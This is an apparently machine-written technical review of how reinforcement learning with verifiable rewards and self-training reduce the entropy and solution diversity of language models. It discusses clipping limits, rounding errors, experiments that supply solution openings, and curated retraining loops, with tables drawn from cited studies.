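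DAPO, the variant of GRPO behind one of the models in the crossover debate, instead raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every token's probability stays within DAPO's limits, the entropy at any point in a text can fall by at most 20% and rise by at most 28% while the model trains on one batch. Entropy therefore has more room to rise than to fall, but the covariance still determines which way it tends to move. With the higher limit, entropy in Xu and colleagues' run fell less far but oscillated. In Petrenko and colleagues' runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks completed with software tools, the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter model sometimes grew out of control.

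Reusing a batch can also reduce entropy. After the first update, the answers come from a slightly outdated policy, and further updates push the model in the same direction again. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, training with GRPO, which made two passes through each batch, removed nearly 90% of the model's entropy. Training with RLOO, a related algorithm that made only one update per batch, removed considerably less.

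Fresh samples don't always help. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with either eight updates per batch or one. Entropy dropped sharply in the first 50 steps of both runs and quickly approached zero. The one-update run also used a learning rate 2.8 times as high, which may have hidden some of the benefit of fresh samples. An explanation from Petrenko and colleagues also fits this result. Fresh samples remove the amplification but leave the positive covariance, which is strong when a model already suits the task, as a mathematics model suits mathematics problems.

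### Rounding errors

Many developers train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with fewer than three significant decimal digits. Near a log-probability of −5, the available values are about 0.03 apart. Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, which training software computes by subtracting their logs and taking the exponential. If the software rounds both logs to bfloat16 before subtracting, the ratio can be off by about 3%.

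These errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but the exponential makes the average ratio slightly too high. Petrenko and colleagues found that with rounding, tokens reached the upper clipping limit more often and the lower limit less often. The probabilities of rewarded tokens therefore stopped rising too early and those of punished tokens could fall too far, which is the opposite of what DAPO's limits are meant to do.

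When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO in the usual way, the model's entropy collapsed. After they fixed the rounding and switched to FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, entropy rose rapidly instead. They conclude that rounding may have caused some of the collapses that other researchers attributed to the training algorithms.

It is less clear which of the two changes mattered. Errors of 3% in both directions raise the average ratio by only about 0.05%, so the rounding bias looks too small to reverse the result on its own. With FP16, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model also compute more similar probabilities for each token, which may explain much of the difference.

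### Low entropy with many strategies, high entropy with one

Suppose a model writes 1,000-token answers. At one token it chooses between two strategies with equal probability, and it is certain of every other token. Its average token entropy is 0.0007, which looks like complete collapse, even though it uses both strategies equally often. A second model always follows the same strategy but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every third token. Its average is 0.23, close to that of Xu and colleagues' model before training.

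Models are more uncertain at some points in a text than at others. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". A decline in entropy is likely to remove strategies only if it happens at these words. A low average entropy per token can also add up to a large total over a long answer. An average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens gives a total of 10 nats, the same as an even choice between about 22,000 texts.

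Part of the decline is simply what learning looks like. For a problem that the model solves with probability ρ, Huang and colleagues, in their distribution-matching analysis, split the entropy of whole answers as follows:

total entropy = h(ρ) + ρ × entropy of correct answers + (1 − ρ) × entropy of wrong answers

The first term, h(ρ), is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and it never exceeds 0.69. While Qwen3-1.7B trained on MATH, the entropy of its wrong answers was usually several times that of its correct ones. Suppose the entropy is 40 for wrong answers and 10 for correct ones, and training raises the success rate from 30% to 70%. Total entropy falls from 31.6 to 19.6, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. The exponential tilt would also lower total entropy without making the correct answers less varied.

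Huang and colleagues suggest that this shift from wrong answers to correct ones partly explains the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted. The shift makes accuracy change almost linearly with entropy, and Cui and colleagues' exponential is also nearly linear at low entropy. But the shift cannot reduce pass@k, so Huang and colleagues look for harmful collapse in the entropy of the correct answers alone. However, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* points out that some of these answers pass the verifier despite faulty reasoning, and variety among those doesn't give the model more valid strategies.

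*BODHI* (2026) provides evidence for both useful and harmful declines. In one test, models navigated mazes, and the experimenters measured entropy at 5,000 corridor positions that offered no real choice of next step. Entropy there was significantly lower in models trained with RLVR than in distilled ones. This is an improvement, because entropy should be low where there is no real choice. In another test, the experimenters sampled 128 continuations of each of 200 partial solutions and used a language model to group them by meaning. The RLVR models produced fewer distinct kinds of continuation. This result is less clear-cut, because a lost kind may have been an error and the grouping depends on another model's output.

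Xu and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B do not show that methods that keep entropy up do better with many attempts, an advantage we would expect if low entropy always meant lost alternatives. Their own method, OPEFO, strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it until the two roughly balance.

| Training | Token entropy during the run | Average accuracy, six benchmarks (%) | pass@64 on AIME24 (%) |
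|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | near zero | 45.5 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | near zero | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | grew out of control late | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| GRPO with the higher upper limit | partly preserved, oscillating | 49.8 | 63.3 |
| OPEFO | stable | 52.4 | 68.4 |

At 64 attempts, both collapsed GRPO models beat the two models trained with an entropy bonus or a higher upper limit. An entropy bonus rewards any kind of uncertainty, and *The Illusion of Diversity* describes how a model can satisfy such a goal by choosing randomly between plausible-looking tokens that lead to invalid reasoning.

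These numbers are rough. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, which is more than OPEFO's lead over one-update GRPO. The entropy-bonus model's reported score also falls from 46.9% at 8 attempts to 43.9% at 16, which is impossible if both figures come from the same set of samples. Xu and colleagues report no pass@k for the base model, so the table can't show whether any method lost coverage.

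A collapsed model may also learn less from further training. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either competition mathematics or AppWorld, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage, while those first trained with DAPO or a method that actively regulates entropy kept exploring and improved more. This held for both task orders, averaged over three runs. The first-stage models differed in more than their entropy, so the experiment doesn't isolate entropy's effect, but the result is consistent with the limit that entropy places on the size of the gradient.

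## Are the lost solutions erased or only rarely chosen?

If a solution never appears in hundreds of samples from a trained model, the model may have lost the ability to carry it out, or it may still have the ability but almost never begin it. To find out which, a researcher can write the opening of the solution into the model's answer and see whether the model finishes it.

The test works because the chance of solving a problem by a particular route has two factors:

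chance of solving by a route = chance of starting it × chance of finishing it once started

Suppose a model used to start a particular route to a solution in 10% of attempts and finish it in half of those. If it now starts the route once in 1,000 attempts and still finishes half of those, it solves the problem that way once in 2,000 attempts. The rate is the same if it starts the route as often as before but finishes only 0.5% of the time. When a solution stops appearing in ordinary samples, those samples can rarely show which change occurred. If the model is given the start of the route, however, it succeeds half the time in the first case and 0.5% of the time in the second.

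### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, ran this test on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must reach a target by combining three or four given numbers with the four arithmetic operations, using each number exactly once. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers know exactly which ones a model misses. They group solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance, so both solutions above share the entrance "4 ×".

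They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and also tested public checkpoints from someone else's GRPO run. The last row of the table gives the share of each problem's valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples, averaged over problems.

| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (%) | 5.1 | 28.5 | 12.1 | 42.9 |
| pass@64 (%) | 50.0 | 37.6 | 63.3 | 57.0 |
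| Valid solutions found (%) | 33.7 | 11.1 | 46.7 | 26.8 |

The PPO comparison starts at step 50 because the base model rarely wrote an answer in the required format and found only 9.7% of the solutions. The losses are therefore measured from an early stage of training, not from the base model. Problems that the PPO model could no longer solve explain only part of the drop. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, the share of solutions found fell from 56.4% to 28.6%.

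To locate the change, Zhou and Li measured the probability of 1,530 valid solutions written by their program at steps 25 and 275. The log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token in the text before the first operator and by 0.28 in the text after it. The opening is much shorter than the rest, so the total drops are closer, at 8.5 and 3.1 nats. This means the openings typically became about 5,000 times less probable and the remainders about 21 times less. The largest drop came three tokens before the operator, not directly before it, so some of the shift may reflect how the program's text begins rather than which number it picks.

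### Supplying the missing opening

Zhou and Li then supplied openings such as "Let me try: 4 *" and had the model write the rest. The table shows how often the trained models reached a correct solution with the intended opening, and how often they reached any correct solution.

| | Intended opening, not supplied | Intended opening, supplied | Any solution, not supplied | Any solution, supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
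| PPO, step 275 | 1.8% | 21.2% | 6.0% | 26.1% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 43.4% | 35.4% |

The jump from 1.8% to 21.2% is the paper's main evidence that the model can still finish solutions it no longer starts. Choosing the remaining arithmetic at random would succeed about 7% of the time, so most of the 21.2% seems to reflect skill. But the unfamiliar test prompt may exaggerate the improvement, because with that prompt and no opening, the PPO model succeeded on only 6.0% of attempts, far below its normal 28.5%. The GRPO model solved problems at its normal rate without an opening. When given one, it used the intended route more often, but less than twice as often, and its overall success rate fell.

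Stronger evidence comes from 28 entrances that the PPO model used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given these entrances, the step-275 model finished correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. Across 359 matched openings, the completion rate rose by 10.7 percentage points over the same period. Training had made these routes rarer without making the model worse at finishing them. This is plausible because all routes use the same arithmetic, so practice on the common ones can help with the rest.

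The result is weaker for openings that were rare from the start. In a separate pool of 800 problems, the later model completed only 8.7% of a broader set of 276 openings that it never used on its own. A route that was once common therefore looks easier to recover than one the model had hardly ever used.

The PPO model also stopped solving 33 problems, with no correct answer in 2,048 samples for each. When the researchers added a workable opening after one of its failed attempts, it reached a correct answer 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% when it continued without one. In ordinary sampling, it had written no readable answer to any of these problems, so part of the apparent loss was a failure to give an answer.

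The same pattern appears in ordinary word problems, though the evidence is less exact. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies a man baked last year, given how many he has now. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it never did so in 64 attempts, and 53 of its answers set up the same equation. Both models could solve the problem, so pass@64 did not fall.

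For GSM8K and MATH500, Zhou and Li collected first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model never used in 64 attempts. When given one of these, the trained model reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. These rates were almost the same as those for all the first calculations they supplied, including ones the trained model still used. However, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the unfamiliar approach, since it can return to its usual method after one calculation.

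### Problems that stay locked

Yang tried a similar test on locked problems, ones the base model had sometimes solved but the trained model never had, and got a very different result. Of 22 problems that ProRL-1.5B had failed in all 256 attempts, 13 stayed unsolved after another 4,096 attempts, half of them made without the usual cutoff on unlikely tokens. For nine of the 13 unsolved problems, Yang took a complete correct solution from the base model and gave ProRL progressively longer openings from it.

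| Correct tokens supplied | Successful continuations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length | 0% |
| 512 | 2 of 288 | 0.7% |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 | 2.3% |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 | 17.2% |

The median solution was 5,813 tokens long, so 4,096 tokens cover about 70% of a typical solution. Even with that much in place, ProRL usually reached a wrong answer. Success rates also varied widely between problems, and one problem accounts for 32 of the 44 successes at 4,096 tokens. ProRL solved it in 4 of 32 attempts with 2,048 tokens and in all 32 with 4,096, which suggests that the deciding step lies between those two points. Without that problem, the success rate at 4,096 tokens would be 5.4%. Five of the eight problems tested at that length had no successes.

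The zeros for short openings are weak evidence because the base model's median success rate on the 22 locked problems was only about 1.2%. A model with that rate would succeed only three or four times in 288 attempts. Yang's figures cover only ProRL's continuations, so they don't show how much the same openings would have helped the base model. The failures after 2,048 and 4,096 tokens are stronger evidence, because openings of that length contain a large part of a working solution.

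For most of these problems, a prompt that starts the right approach would not be enough to restore the solution. But the results don't show that training destroyed the necessary knowledge, because the model can fail at a late decision even when it can carry out the steps before it. On the olympiad problem with overlapping corner regions, for example, ProRL sometimes found the necessary correction and then abandoned it.

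### Why might the two tests disagree?

In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens of arithmetic remain once a model has chosen its first number and operation, whereas Yang's models had to continue for thousands of tokens, with many chances to go wrong. Zhou and Li's own results also suggest that the amount of work remaining matters. On 82 four-number problems, the PPO model completed only 4.9% of the supplied openings, compared with the 1.3% expected from blind choices. In another test, the later model's advantage over the earlier one shrank as more of the calculation remained.

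The researchers also selected their cases differently. The model had regularly used all 28 entrances in Countdown earlier in training, and many belonged to problems it could still solve another way. Yang chose problems on which the trained model had failed thousands of times, which favours the most persistent failures. Eight of the nine problems came from the corpus used to train DeepScaleR and one from MATH500, so they are also a narrow sample of mathematics.

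A competing wrong answer may also matter, since ProRL gave the same wrong answer in most attempts at its locked problems. In Countdown, a model can calculate whether an expression equals the target, so it has little reason to choose a wrong one. It can't check a plausible answer to a competition problem this way, and if it strongly prefers that answer, it can return to it from many points in a solution.

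The two experiments also differ in model, training method and length of training, and neither varies these factors one at a time. A fairer comparison would take long problems that a model still solves by one method and give it the start of a solution by another method it no longer uses. If the model usually finished those solutions, problem length alone could not explain Yang's failures.

### Recovery without retraining

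The simplest way to look for missing solutions is to raise the sampling temperature. Zhou and Li tried 20 settings on the PPO model from step 275, with 320 samples per problem. The table compares some of these settings with the step-50 model.

| Model and sampling | pass@1 (%) | pass@64 (%) | Valid solutions found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 275, temperature 0.7, default cutoff | 28.4 | 37.7 | 10.8 |
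| Step 275, temperature 1.0, no cutoff | 26.7 | 43.2 | 14.9 |
| Step 275, temperature 2.0, no cutoff | 0.9 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
| Step 275, temperature 2.0, relative cutoff | 23.8 | 46.7 | 19.4 |
| Step 50, temperature 0.7, default cutoff | 5.1 | 50.0 | 33.7 |

The default cutoff keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The relative cutoff drops any token less than 5% as likely as the top one, which prevents a high temperature from producing nonsense. With the relative cutoff, a temperature of 2.0 recovered almost three quarters of the lost pass@64 and a little over a third of the missing solutions, but lowered pass@1 by 4.6 points.

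In these results, changes to decoding restored some variety, although Zhou and Li conclude that they fail to. The later model therefore still held some of the missing solutions at low probability. The best setting was chosen on the same problems used to measure it, so its advantage may be slightly overstated. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, a higher temperature helped only slightly.

In Countdown, giving each workable opening an equal share of the attempts also raised the chance of solving a problem, by 14.8 points over ordinary resampling with the same number of generated tokens. At step 50, when the model still used a wider range of openings, the same procedure brought no clear gain. The procedure requires a list of openings that can lead to a solution, which a program can supply for Countdown but not for most problems.

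Without such a list, a user can ask the model for alternatives. In Verbalized Sampling, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one according to those probabilities. The method is meant to counter the loss of variety caused by human raters' preference for familiar text, rather than by a verifier's reward.

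Asking a model to state probabilities may add little to asking it for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on simple questions with many possible answers, allowing up to 100 answers per question. A plain request for all answers covered 92.4% of the possibilities with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89.3% with Llama and 77.6% with GPT-4o. A reworked version did slightly better than the plain request with Llama, at 93.8%, and worse with GPT-4o, at 87.2%.

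Listing many answers to an open question is also much easier than finding a second method for a hard problem. When Zhou and Li asked their PPO model for a different valid method, the share of solutions it found rose by only 1.4 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was zero.

*PRISM* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that a loss of variety can lie in the model's weights, which prompts and sampling settings don't change. A developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint can partly restore the old weights. Zhou and Li did this with a PPO model by replacing the weights in layers 20 to 28 with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. On 100 Countdown problems with 64 samples each, the share of solutions found rose from 11.1% to 15.2%. Pass@1 rose from 27.8% to 30.5%, though the interval for that change also includes a small decrease.

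Taking half of the 64 samples from each checkpoint found more solutions (21.1%) but lowered pass@1 to 16.1%, because the earlier model is much less accurate. This can still be worthwhile when a verifier is available.

Mixing checkpoints lets the developer partly reverse the loss, but some of the recovered solutions may come from the restored weights. It is therefore weaker evidence about what the trained model retains than supplying openings or raising the temperature, which test the trained model itself. The Countdown results also do not show that mixing would help with Yang's locked problems, where the model often fails long after the opening.

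## Does imitating filtered samples narrow a model too, and does it worsen with each round?

The first update in rejection-sampling fine-tuning points in the same direction as a policy-gradient update in reinforcement learning, even though rejection sampling never trains a model on its wrong answers. The methods diverge only after that update. Whether variety then shrinks with each round depends on how the developer filters and counts the samples.

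### The same first step

Let π(y) be the probability of answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The success rate on a problem, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters, are

success rate = Σ π(y) r(y)

gradient = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

The second line uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. Its last sum is an average over the model's own samples. Only correct samples contribute to it, each adding the change that makes that sample more probable. Imitating the correct samples gives the same sum. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write the objective of rejection sampling in this form, with a threshold on the model's own score in place of r.

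GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, but with fresh samples this makes less difference than it seems. Subtracting a constant from every reward changes the expected gradient by that constant times Σ ∇π(y), which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The subtraction does affect the noise, since imitation, unlike GRPO, still updates the model when every answer in a group is correct.

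Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove that this noise eventually leaves a softmax policy giving a single good answer, even when several are equally good. Their policy chooses between those good answers and one bad one. At each step it samples an answer, and training makes that answer more probable if it is good, which amounts to imitating each correct sample once. The theorem assumes a small enough step size and no KL penalty. It covers only the limit of endless training, so it doesn't establish how fast the policy narrows.

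### Training on an older model's samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a fixed set of answers, and by the second pass the model has moved away from the policy that generated them. Reusing a fixed set can preserve variety. In the earlier three-answer example, training on a very large filtered set ends with the two correct answers at probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, because those are their shares in the data. Training on fresh samples instead widened their ratio to about ten to one by the time the model reached 99% success.

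With an exact verifier, unlimited samples and a model that can reproduce any distribution, imitation does not narrow the model's distribution over correct answers. Further rounds would change nothing, since the filter has no wrong answers left to remove. The fast collapse in the STaR simulation came from its update rule, not from filtering alone.

Real training sets are small, however. If the developer keeps four correct samples per problem, an answer that makes up 25% of the model's correct samples is missing from the set 32% of the time. When each round's model copies the proportions in its training set, the chance that two correct answers differ shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round, where n is the number of samples kept per problem. After five rounds, this chance falls from 0.375 to about 0.09 with four samples, but only to 0.34 with 50. This is the same genetic drift as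 before, with one generation per round. Several passes over the data bring the model closer to copying the set exactly, including proportions that arose by chance.

### Rounds that compound

The calculation so far treats each problem separately. When problems share strategies, as in Liu's model, filtering favours the strategy that succeeds on more problems, and this bias grows with each round.

In the earlier two-strategy example, A solves 80% of the problems, B solves the rest, and the policy starts by using A 60% of the time. Among the correct samples, A outnumbers B by 0.6 × 0.8 to 0.4 × 0.2, or six to one. A model that imitates them uses A 86% of the time, and every further round multiplies the ratio of A to B by four. If the developer instead keeps the same number of correct samples for every problem, and every problem yields that many, A supplies exactly 80% of the data in each round,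 however rarely the policy uses B.

| Round | A's share, all correct samples kept | pass@1 | pass@16 | A's share, equal number per problem | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

A cap on examples per problem thus gives up some first-try accuracy but prevents most of the loss at 16 attempts. Training on equal numbers of examples per problem follows the gradient of the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the average success rate, which gives hard problems more weight. Removing near-duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did by keeping one solution per list of equations, also gives rare methods more weight within a problem. Like the rest of Liu's model, the example assumes that the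 policy can't learn which strategy suits which problem.

### Solutions that the model did not write

Much of the evidence that imitation narrows a model comes from training on solutions written by people or other models, so it may not apply to training on a model's own samples. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a collection of rephrased GSM8K and MATH problems with worked solutions. Pass@1 kept improving over ten epochs, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined. When sampled 100 times on each GSM8K test problem, later Gemma checkpoints produced fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations.

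The success rates on individual problems also moved toward the extremes, with more problems that the model nearly always or almost never solved. Dang and colleagues connect this to pass@k with an inequality for k of 2 or more:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [ (1 − average success rate)² + variance of success rates ]^(k/2)

At k = 2 the two sides are equal. In the invented two-problem test from the start, for example, training raised the average success rate from 0.275 to 0.45, but it also raised the variance from 0.05 to 0.20, so pass@2 rose only from 0.42 to 0.50. If the variance had stayed at 0.05, pass@2 would have reached 0.65.

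The formula is much less informative at large k. For 64 attempts, it gives a ceiling of almost 1 both before and after training, although the true values are 0.98 and 0.53. Dang and colleagues write that the rise in variance "directly explains" the drop in pass@k, but a lower ceiling does not prove that pass@k itself is lower. With many attempts, pass@k depends mainly on how many problems have a success rate close to zero, which the variance measures only roughly.

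Repetition also causes part of the loss. With the best ordinary sampling, one of the small models solved about 57% of GSM8K problems in two attempts, but submitting its two most probable distinct answers would have solved 76%. Often the right answer was the model's second most probable one, but the second sample repeated the first.

The effect was milder with a stronger teacher. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on about 114,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on AIME24. The model's answers became less varied, but pass@k kept rising, although pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly than pass@1. Coverage also grew in the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested and in Yang's run on reference solutions. Training on new solutions can add more coverage than the narrowing removes, but a model's own samples contain less that is new.

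Training a model on its own samples doesn't reliably repair the damage either. When Dang and colleagues continued training their Qwen checkpoints with reinforcement learning, pass@k at larger k could fall further while pass@1 improved. The abstract *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports the same decline and adds that pass@k also failed to recover with self-improvement.

### Several rounds on the model's own answers

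Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, tested repeated self-training with an exact check on the final answer. They first trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the solutions that came with each dataset. In every later round, the model wrote 50 answers to each training problem, and they trained it on the correct ones. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of correct and wrong answers to train the model away from the wrong ones as well. A third procedure alternated between the two methods.

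First-try accuracy improved, then levelled off or fell after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, imitation alone raised Llama 2 from 41.6% to 53.9% and Mistral from 61.8% to 68.9%. Alternating imitation with DPO brought Mistral to 72.8%.

Wu and colleagues also sampled 50 answers per problem from Mistral after each round and measured variety in wording, variety in meaning and, for mathematics, the share of distinct equations. All three fell over the rounds, even among correct answers. DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than imitation did, but it also lost variety. Since DPO trains the model away from failed answers and imitation doesn't, the lack of such training cannot be the main cause of the loss.

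Wu and colleagues then took the problems that a later model solved on its single most likely attempt but the first-round model did not, and gave the first-round model up to 64 tries at each. It solved nearly all of them. Repeated training had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, though on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple choice, 64 random guesses would be enough to hit the right answer. They didn't run the reverse comparison, on problems the later model had lost, so their results show a loss of variety but not a loss of coverage.

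Song and colleagues did track pass@k over the rounds, but with a weaker filter, the model's own judgment. Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged their own GSM8K answers right or wrong and trained on the ones they approved. To measure how much a round could still achieve, the researchers subtracted the accuracy of all the model's samples from the accuracy of the approved ones. This gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. On both GSM8K and MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose from round to round at small k and fell at large k.

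Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. A filter with this bias widens the gap between common and rare correct answers every round, which an exact filter does not. If the filter approves a common correct answer 90% of the time and a rare one 60% of the time, each round multiplies the ratio between them by 1.5, so a lead of three to one becomes about 23 to one after five rounds. The main experiment can't separate this effect from drift or from shared strategies. Both papers used models that are now several generations old, so the direction of their results is a better guide than the size.

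### Selection by preference

Users rarely mark an output simply right or wrong. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for a request, the user picks one to enlarge, and at least one public dataset consists of the pictures picked. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model what happens when each new model trains on such choices from the previous one. The user sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(reward). For large K, a model that copies the chosen outputs perfectly has the distribution

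new probability(x) = old probability(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r) under the old model

This is the exponential tilt again. Applying it for t rounds is equivalent to a single tilt with a KL penalty of strength 1/t, so each round weakens the effective penalty for moving away from the original model.

The average of exp(r) under the new model follows from the formula:

new average = old average + variance of exp(r) / old average

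The average of exp(r) rises each round as long as outputs differ in reward, and it rises faster the more they differ. Because the average can't exceed exp(r) for the best possible output, the increases over all rounds have a finite sum, so the variance of exp(r) must shrink to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove this for any K of at least 2.

In the limit, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions relative to each other as in the first model. A pass-or-fail reward therefore keeps all correct answers, which agrees with the earlier calculation. A graded reward eliminates every correct answer that scores below the best, even if the differences are small. For example, users might prefer correct solution A to correct solution B 62% of the time (a reward difference of 0.5), while the first model writes A in 25% of its answers.

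| Rounds | First solution's share, curated outputs only | First solution's share, half reference data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.37 |

In the last column, half of each round's training set is reference data from the original distribution, so no output can fall below half its original probability, however strongly users dislike it. Their preferences still have an effect, but it levels off. The reference data can be human-made or saved from the first model's samples, since both work the same way in the theory.

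Ferbach and colleagues also bound how far the model can drift from the reference if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of candidates (so less than a quarter with four candidates). The lower bound on each output's probability does not require this condition, but it assumes that the model reproduces its training mixture exactly.

They trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and in each of ten rounds kept 2,500 of 50,000 generated pictures. When they favoured pictures that a classifier labelled with confidence, the classes became steadily more unequal in size, even though they didn't deliberately favour any class. Mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly equal, and the average reward still rose.

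### How model collapse differs

Ferbach and colleagues contrast their setting with earlier studies of retraining without selection, which found severe degradation when each model learned only from its predecessor's raw output. Researchers usually call this degradation model collapse. A perfect copy of an unfiltered distribution would change nothing, so all the change comes from error. Each new model loses the outputs missing from its finite training sample and copies its predecessor's flaws, and no filter removes bad results.

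Quality therefore falls in model collapse, while in a filtered loop it usually rises as variety falls. A developer who tracks only first-try accuracy would notice model collapse but miss the filtered loop's loss of variety. Fresh real data helps with both problems. For unfiltered retraining, Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model starting close enough to the best achievable fit returns to it if that fit is good and the synthetic share is not too large. A filtered loop with a poor filter can lose both quality and variety.

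### Conflicting preferences can preserve variety

Ferbach and colleagues assume that every selection follows the same reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let two rewards take turns at random, the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Two groups of users with different tastes would have this effect. For a large set of candidates, the update becomes

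new probability(x) = old probability(x) × [ q × exp(r₁(x)) / average of exp(r₁) + (1 − q) × exp(r₂(x)) / average of exp(r₂) ]

The two averages preserve variety because when the outputs that the first group likes become rare, the average of exp(r₁) falls, and each remaining one gets a larger boost. If the groups like clearly different outputs, the first group's favourites settle at a share close to q. If their tastes overlap somewhat, the share can be further from q, and Falahati and colleagues derive limits for it. For q = 0.5, the share stays between 0.375 and 0.625 if the factor by which each group's reward multiplies the other group's favourites is at most a fifth of the factor for its own. The proof also requires both kinds of output to be present at the start and all other outputs to lose share in every round. If a group prefers some of its favourites to others, the outputs can still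 narrow within that set.

Experiments on CIFAR-10, with two classes as the competing preferences, support the theory only when the preferences are fairly balanced. The table compares the measured class entropy with the entropy of a split between q and 1 − q.

| q | Measured class entropy | Entropy of a q to 1 − q split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
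| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

At q = 0.4 and 0.5, variety survived, as did some pictures from other classes. At q = 0.3, the less frequent preference should have kept 30% of the pictures, but the generator produced almost only one class.

A small set of candidates might explain this. Suppose each group always picks its own preferred kind of output when it can, and one group makes a fraction q of the selections. Once that group's preferred outputs are rare, a set of K candidates includes one with a probability of about K times their share of the model's outputs. Only that group picks it, so their share is multiplied by about q × K each round. With four candidates and q = 20%, the share shrinks by a fifth each round, and these outputs eventually disappear. The large-K theory doesn't predict this because it assumes that every set of candidates includes each group's preferred kind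 of output.

In a text experiment, Falahati and colleagues retrained the small model GPT-2 under two preferences for different answer lengths. Answer lengths remained more varied when the two target lengths were further apart. But a model can vary the length of its answers while using a single strategy, so the experiment shows only that conflicting preferences preserve variety in the feature they conflict over.

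## When does training on self-generated samples add abilities?

Some RLVR models still outperform their base models when both get hundreds of attempts at each problem. This is the main evidence that training can add abilities, but it doesn't prove that the model learned anything new, because the exponential tilt also raises pass@k at every k just by making existing correct answers more likely. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a tilt with λ = 0.2 raises the rate to about 1.5%. With 256 attempts, the base model would solve the problem 2.5% of the time and the tilted model 98% of the time. An experimenter who drew that many samples would usually conclude that training had added an ability.

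For someone limited to 256 attempts, the training has added abilities. But this claim depends on the number of attempts, and a fair count also includes the problems the model stopped solving.

### ProRL, question by question

*Prolonged Reinforcement Learning Expands Reasoning Boundaries in Large Language Models* (2025) bases its claim on ProRL-1.5B. This model was trained with GRPO for at least 17 times as many steps as Yang's controlled runs, starting from a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To keep entropy from collapsing, the training used separate upper and lower clipping limits, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. The training tasks included puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated tasks.

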